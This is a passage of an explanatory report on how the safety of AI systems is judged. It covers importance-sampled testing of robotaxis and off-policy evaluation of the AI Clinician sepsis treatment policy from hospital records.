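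### Simulating mostly the dangerous moments

Nearly all driving is uneventful, so a simulator can save time by skipping to the dangerous parts. Suppose that a car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and that the car being tested crashes in one such encounter out of 50. It crashes once every 5 million miles, so a developer would have to simulate 500 million miles to observe 100 crashes. If the simulator makes dangerous cut-ins 1,000 times as common, 500,000 miles are enough. The developer then counts each crash as a thousandth of a crash, which gives 0.1 crashes in 500,000 miles, or one in 5 million, as before. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*.

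In real traffic, danger usually arises from several road users acting in sequence, and it is hard to know which actions to make more common in a test. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to find these actions, removing uneventful moments from the training data so that the drivers learned only from critical ones. They then put a real automated car on test tracks and surrounded it with the simulated drivers. The tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in ordinary traffic would have. Feng and colleagues tracked how unlikely each manoeuvre is in real traffic, so they could convert the crashes into a rate. The Go attacker also learned to find rare weaknesses, but its wins did not show how often KataGo would lose in normal play.

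The saving depends on new assumptions. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate for that situation is twice the estimate. The simulated drivers also have to react as people would, and Gigaflow's three million km between incidents showed how much the results depend on the surrounding traffic. Like self-play, the method can't produce a situation that is missing from the simulator, such as a stopped school bus.

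Developers can also replay known crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it can't reveal a new kind that only a robotaxi would cause.

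A third way is to predict deaths from the number of injuries, which are much more common. This assumes that the same share of injury crashes is fatal for robotaxis as for human drivers. The share that is serious or fatal already differs. According to Waymo's figures, it was about 1.6 percent for Waymo's cars and 5.7 percent for human drivers. This difference favours Waymo, but a new fault could reverse it.

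Developers can also use what they knew about the car before it was on the road. A post on a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, although nobody would build one without many precautions. Suppose a new car has either 0.2 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and its engineers have good reason to put the chance of the higher rate at 10 percent. After 100 million miles without a death, that chance falls to about 2 percent. If they had started at 50 percent, it would still be 14 percent. The post concedes that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand, so the earlier evidence, such as a safety case, has to be good.

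### A low crash rate with one repeated fault

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still do one dangerous thing repeatedly. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year, with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It would have about 139 injury crashes a year, compared with 784 for human drivers over the same distance. Suppose its cars also illegally pass a stopped school bus once every 1.2 million miles, the rate at which Waymo's cars received citations for this in autumn 2025. If one in 500 of the resulting 173 or so violations a year hits a child, the fleet would injure a child this way about once every three years.

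The fault adds about 0.35 injury crashes a year to the fleet's 139, and the fleet still has 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. No analysis of injury rates would detect the fault, although someone watching the bus stop would notice it. Fixing the fault would also barely change the crash rate, so the company can't use that rate to check the fix.

Those who put outcomes first can fairly reply that taking such a fleet off the road would do more harm than the fault does. When its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. This is a strong argument against banning the whole fleet, but not against requiring a repair or keeping the cars away from school buses until the fault is fixed. The average crash rate is a good basis for deciding whether a city is better off with the robotaxis, but deciding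 whether a particular danger is acceptable requires comparing the fleet with the same fleet after a repair.

### New software and old miles

Waymo drove its 271 million miles with many versions of its software. It argues that combining the data is justified because splitting it would make each part too small for firm conclusions, and because researchers often combine different manufacturers' versions of a safety feature. Most of the miles are also recent because the fleet has grown. But passengers ride with the current version, and an update can change how the car behaves everywhere at once.

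Suppose the company replaces its software every four weeks, after 16 million miles. At its usual rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes with each version, compared with 60 for human drivers over the same distance. These counts are enough to show that a new version is still safer than human drivers, but not that it is as safe as the previous version. If the company investigated whenever it counted 17 or more crashes, it would investigate about 5 percent of harmless updates, but only about 44 percent of updates that raised the injury rate by half. For deaths, even the lower threshold of 136 million miles would take 34 weeks to drive without an update.

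Miles driven with an earlier version of the software still provide some evidence of safety if most of the software is unchanged, but the developer has to show that the change has no effect elsewhere, which can be difficult, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed. Developers can replay thousands of recorded encounters with the new version before release. This is much faster than driving, but it only tests situations that they have recorded and thought to include. Using the same software on freeways or in snow raises a similar problem. Waymo acknowledges that neither its own data nor its human benchmark includes appreciable snowfall.

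Waymo's record over 271 million miles is better evidence about how the company approves its software than about any single version. Waymo could hardly have kept its injury rate so low over that distance if its approval process regularly let through dangerous updates. But the same process also approved the update that made cars drive past stopped school buses, a fault that caused harm too rarely to affect the injury rate.

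## Whether a treatment policy can be judged from old patient records

Off-policy evaluation tries to judge a new treatment policy from records of how doctors treated earlier patients. Researchers use it because no hospital would let an untested policy treat thousands of patients just to measure the death rate, whereas a developer can test a Go program by letting it play and a robotaxi by counting its crashes. Much of the debate about whether off-policy evaluation works concerns one system, the AI Clinician.

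### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors support the patient's circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but they vary widely in how much of each they give and when. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, looked for better doses in hospital records. They built the system as follows:

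1. They took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and set a fifth aside for testing.
2. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, using 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 states, each a group of patients in similar condition.
4. The researchers divided the doses of each drug into five levels, including none, which gave 25 combinations.
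5. They counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each combination, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
6. From these counts, an algorithm worked out which combination in each state had the highest expected reward. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned 100 points, and one who died earned −100.

The team built 500 versions, kept the one with the best cautious estimate on the Boston test patients, and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. Those records didn't show survival at 90 days, so the test used survival to the end of the hospital stay. The policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. If later rewards are not discounted, these values correspond to death rates of about 8 and 22 percent. An improvement that large is suspicious, because Komorowski and colleagues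 noted that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. It recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for doctors. Patients whose actual doses came closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

The university's announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, presented the AI Clinician as a possible help to patients. The system had not treated anyone, so any figure comparing its decisions with doctors' was an estimate from records of what doctors did. One such figure appeared in a trade report, *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, which said the system's decisions had matched or beaten the doctors' 98 percent of the time.

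### Giving more weight to the records that match

The researchers made their estimate with *weighted importance sampling*. Let d(a | s) be the probability that doctors give dose a to a patient in state s, and π(a | s) the probability that the new policy would. A patient's record with T decisions gets the weight

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / d(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / d(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / d(a_T | s_T)].

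The estimated value of the policy is then the weighted average of the patients' total rewards, G:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Suppose doctors make one dosing decision for each of 100 similar patients, giving 20 a high dose and 80 a low dose. To evaluate a policy that always gives the high dose, the method assigns each high-dose patient a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5 and each low-dose patient a weight of 0, so the 20 high-dose patients represent all 100.

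Few patients' records match a policy through many decisions in a row. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, one record in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches the policy over ten steps, or about 17 records out of 17,000. If a fifth of patients die whatever the dose, there is about a 12 percent chance that no more than one of those 17 died. A useless policy would then seem to cut the death rate from 20 percent to 6 percent or less. The AI Clinician's records averaged about 14 steps. At the same rate of agreement, only about one record in 17,000 would match throughout.

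Komorowski and colleagues kept the other records by assuming that the policy would follow its own recommendation 99 percent of the time and choose something else 1 percent of the time. Every record then has some weight, but in the ten-step example the 17 full matches still have about 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent, of the total weight.

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) explains that the estimates vary most when treatment involves many steps and the new policy differs a lot from the doctors'. A common remedy it describes is the *doubly robust* estimator, which starts from a model's prediction of the reward and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. If the model predicts 60 and the patient's reward is 70, the weight multiplies the difference of 10 instead of the full 70. This makes the estimate vary less, provided the model predicts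 well.

### Reasons that the records leave out

Three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which warns about these problems. In one evaluation of a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, only a few dozen effectively counted toward the result. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do, because a policy close to current practice matches more of the records.

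They also warn that doctors act on information that the records don't contain. For example, suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but their doctors can see that 50 of them are sicker. The doctors give those 50 a high dose, and 20 die. They give the other 50 a low dose, and 5 die. Suppose also that the dose makes no difference to anyone. If the new policy always gives the low dose, each low-dose patient has a weight of 2 and the rest have 0, so the policy's estimated death rate is 10 percent. Its actual death rate would be 25 percent if it treated all 100 patients.

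More records of patients treated in the same way would narrow the confidence interval, but they would not correct this error.

### No treatment scored better than the doctors

The AI Clinician's own results contained a warning of this kind. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They found it hard to believe that septic patients would do better untreated.

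In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that the method evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way. If it had, it would mostly have recommended giving nothing, but it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

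The first part of the reply is convincing, but it also confirms that the method can give a high score to withholding treatment from people who need it. The second part is weaker because the AI Clinician learned its doses from counts of how patients moved between states, and the researchers used importance sampling only to score and select the finished versions. Its preference for vasopressors is therefore little evidence of whether the scoring was biased.

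Jeter and colleagues also objected that the evaluation could favour the policy in difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly against a policy that would have given different doses. Komorowski and colleagues answered that when the policy and the doctors differ, the record gives little evidence about which was right, and that nothing indicated a bias towards the least sick patients. The weights are meant to adjust for how sick patients are, but they can adjust only for differences that the 750 states capture.

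To show that the policy was safe, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended combination to more than 5 percent of patients. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, they had given it to 5 percent or fewer. At most one record in 400 would match the policy through two such decisions in a row. In a further check, the model predicted a death rate of 22.47 percent under the doctors' treatment, almost exactly the actual 22.5 percent. That is good evidence that the model reproduces outcomes under the doctors' treatment, but not that it can predict outcomes under a different policy.

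The low death rate among patients who received roughly the recommended doses is also weak evidence, because patients given extra fluid may have been sicker to begin with. The comparison also averaged each patient's doses, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match, a flaw that Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged.

### A patient left with low blood pressure

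Jeter and colleagues tried to rebuild the system, using hourly time blocks and 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one case proves little. They added that the patient's real doctors had also tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours, probably for a reason not recorded in the data. If so, the case illustrates the problem of missing information that Gottesman and colleagues describe.

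The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the policy for keeping blood pressure up, since rewarding only survival doesn't teach it why doctors give vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials of different blood-pressure targets had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements can reduce survival later. Their argument is stronger, because blood pressure is a proxy and survival is much closer to what patients want. But survival is recorded only once, at the end of a long treatment, so it gives a learning algorithm little guidance about any one dose. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, try to get more guidance by learning the objective from clinical notes.

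The two groups disagreed less about safety than the tone of their exchange suggests. Komorowski and colleagues called their system "nowhere near ready" to dose patients directly, and said it needed testing on new patients first.

### Four dangerous decisions

Some of the AI Clinician's developers later worked with safety engineers from York to apply AMLAS, the York method for building a safety case, to the system (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They defined four decisions that would usually be dangerous, then counted how often doctors had made them among 984,269 recorded decisions.

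| Dangerous decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition arose | Doctors made the dangerous decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Highest vasopressor dose | High blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
| Highest fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres of excess fluid and high pressure in the central veins | 9,409 | 37% |

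By this count, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, about 2.2 percent of the total. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 in the same situations. The team then added a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision and retrained the system, which reduced the number to 18,929, or 1.9 percent.

This evidence is more reliable than the estimate of lives saved, because researchers can look up what a policy recommends for a recorded patient without guessing what would have happened next. But the improvement was modest, as the retrained policy still made 88 percent as many unsafe recommendations as the doctors had made unsafe decisions. If survival still earned 100 points and death −100, one 30-point penalty equalled a 15-percentage-point change in the risk of death. The policy could therefore still prefer an unsafe dose if the model predicted a benefit larger than the penalty. Festor and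 colleagues chose the size of the penalty by trial and error, a practice that Knox and colleagues criticise in driving research.

A fixed limit could have blocked all four decisions, but it might have harmed some patients. After certain brain haemorrhages, for example, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high. The records probably also include dying patients whose doctors had chosen not to treat their low blood pressure. Some of the "unsafe" decisions were therefore probably correct, but they can't be identified from the data.

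### A score that changes with the reward

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy. The original scored 99.5 and the retrained one 90, which they describe as only slightly lower. They expected a lower score because the retrained policy lost points for unsafe decisions, while the original was scored without that penalty.

The two numbers therefore measure different things. On the original scale, and ignoring discounting, the fall of 9.5 points could mean either that survival stayed the same and the policy received about one penalty for every three patients, or that it received no penalties and nearly 5 more patients in every 100 died. To find out whether the safety changes led to more deaths, the researchers would have to score both policies on survival alone, and they would still face the problems of matching and missing information.

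The values are also hard to believe. If the scale was unchanged, 99.5 means that almost nobody dies of sepsis, and the value of 0 estimated for the doctors means that half their patients died. The death rate in the original Boston records was about a fifth.

### When to add a second drug

Later researchers have asked narrower questions, which helps with matching. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. Each hour, their policy chose only whether to start a second drug, vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it mainly on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and the dose of norepinephrine.

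The policy recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of patients, while doctors had given it to 31 percent. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five. When doctors' decisions agreed with the policy, the odds of death in hospital were 19 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 27 percent), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

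This is better evidence than there was for the AI Clinician. Kalimouttou and colleagues used several independent sets of records and checked that their method didn't find effects where none should exist, such as on whether a patient died in an odd- or even-numbered hour. But at least 56 percent of the patients never received a drug that the policy recommended, so there is least data where the policy differs most from what doctors did. An unrecorded factor that raised both agreement with the policy and the risk of death by about 46 percent could account for the whole result. The result also stopped being statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks, or when they gave every part of the reward the same weight.

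In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than doctors do. The researchers did not test the policy on new patients, and they want randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

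### Checking the estimates in a simulator

Jeter and colleagues complained that a four-hour block can hide a sudden fall in blood pressure and the treatment that corrected it, so a doctor appears to have given vasopressors to a patient with normal pressure. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reports a similar problem in real intensive-care records of insulin treatment. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block, the usual way of preparing the data reversed their order in more than 70 percent of cases, so the reading looked like a result of the insulin change.

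They then did something that researchers can't do with sepsis patients, and compared estimates from records with what really happened. They used the simulator of type 1 diabetes that the FDA accepts in place of animal trials:

1. A competent simulated doctor treated 30 virtual patients at irregular intervals, which produced a set of records.
2. Three learning algorithms trained on the original records and on versions divided into regular time steps.
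3. An off-policy method estimated each policy's performance from the records on which it had trained.
4. Each policy then treated the virtual patients, and the researchers measured the results.

Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated doctor. The estimates had been 1.5 to 3 times too high for policies trained on two- or four-hour blocks. Estimates from the original records were reasonably accurate for the two more advanced algorithms.

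The experiment used a different off-policy method from the AI Clinician's and tested insulin rather than vasopressors, so the size of the error may be different for sepsis. The accurate estimates also came from favourable conditions, since the simulated doctor saw nothing at the bedside that was missing from the records. Still, the experiment shows that someone relying on a record-based estimate could approve a policy that is worse than the care it would replace. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours and got the best overall results with one and two hours, but they also had to judge their policies from records.

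### What records can rule out

Old records are useful for exposing bad policies. A developer can list what a policy would have recommended for thousands of real patients and reject the policy if the doses are often dangerous. Festor and colleagues' count allows this kind of check. Obermeyer and colleagues used a similar method to find the fault in the cost-based program.

Developers can also use patient records to detect a bad evaluation. If giving no treatment scores better than what the doctors did, if a few dozen patients determine the result, or if the benefit disappears with a different block length, the estimate is not a sound basis for treating anyone. These checks take little work, and a developer can run them before involving a patient.

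Records can't establish that a new policy would save lives unless they contain every important reason for the doctors' decisions and enough patients who received the doses it recommends. Researchers can count those patients, but they can't fully check whether a reason is missing, because the data don't show what was left out. Records provide the strongest evidence about a small change to a treatment that doctors already vary for reasons unrelated to how sick the patient is, such as which doctor is on duty.

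Few developers have tested their policies on anything but existing records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that trained policies on existing data. Forty-five relied on records alone, two used simulators, and three tested their policies on people, including one policy for insulin. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the evidence on learned fluid strategies as retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

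The AI Clinician has reached the stage of live observation. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study by Imperial College London with a planned 15 participants. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study with 64 participants, in which senior intensive-care doctors evaluate the system on patients with sepsis. Such studies can show whether the software works with live data and whether doctors find its advice sensible, but they are far too small to measure its effect on survival. A randomised trial would need about 1,450 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20 to 16 percent.
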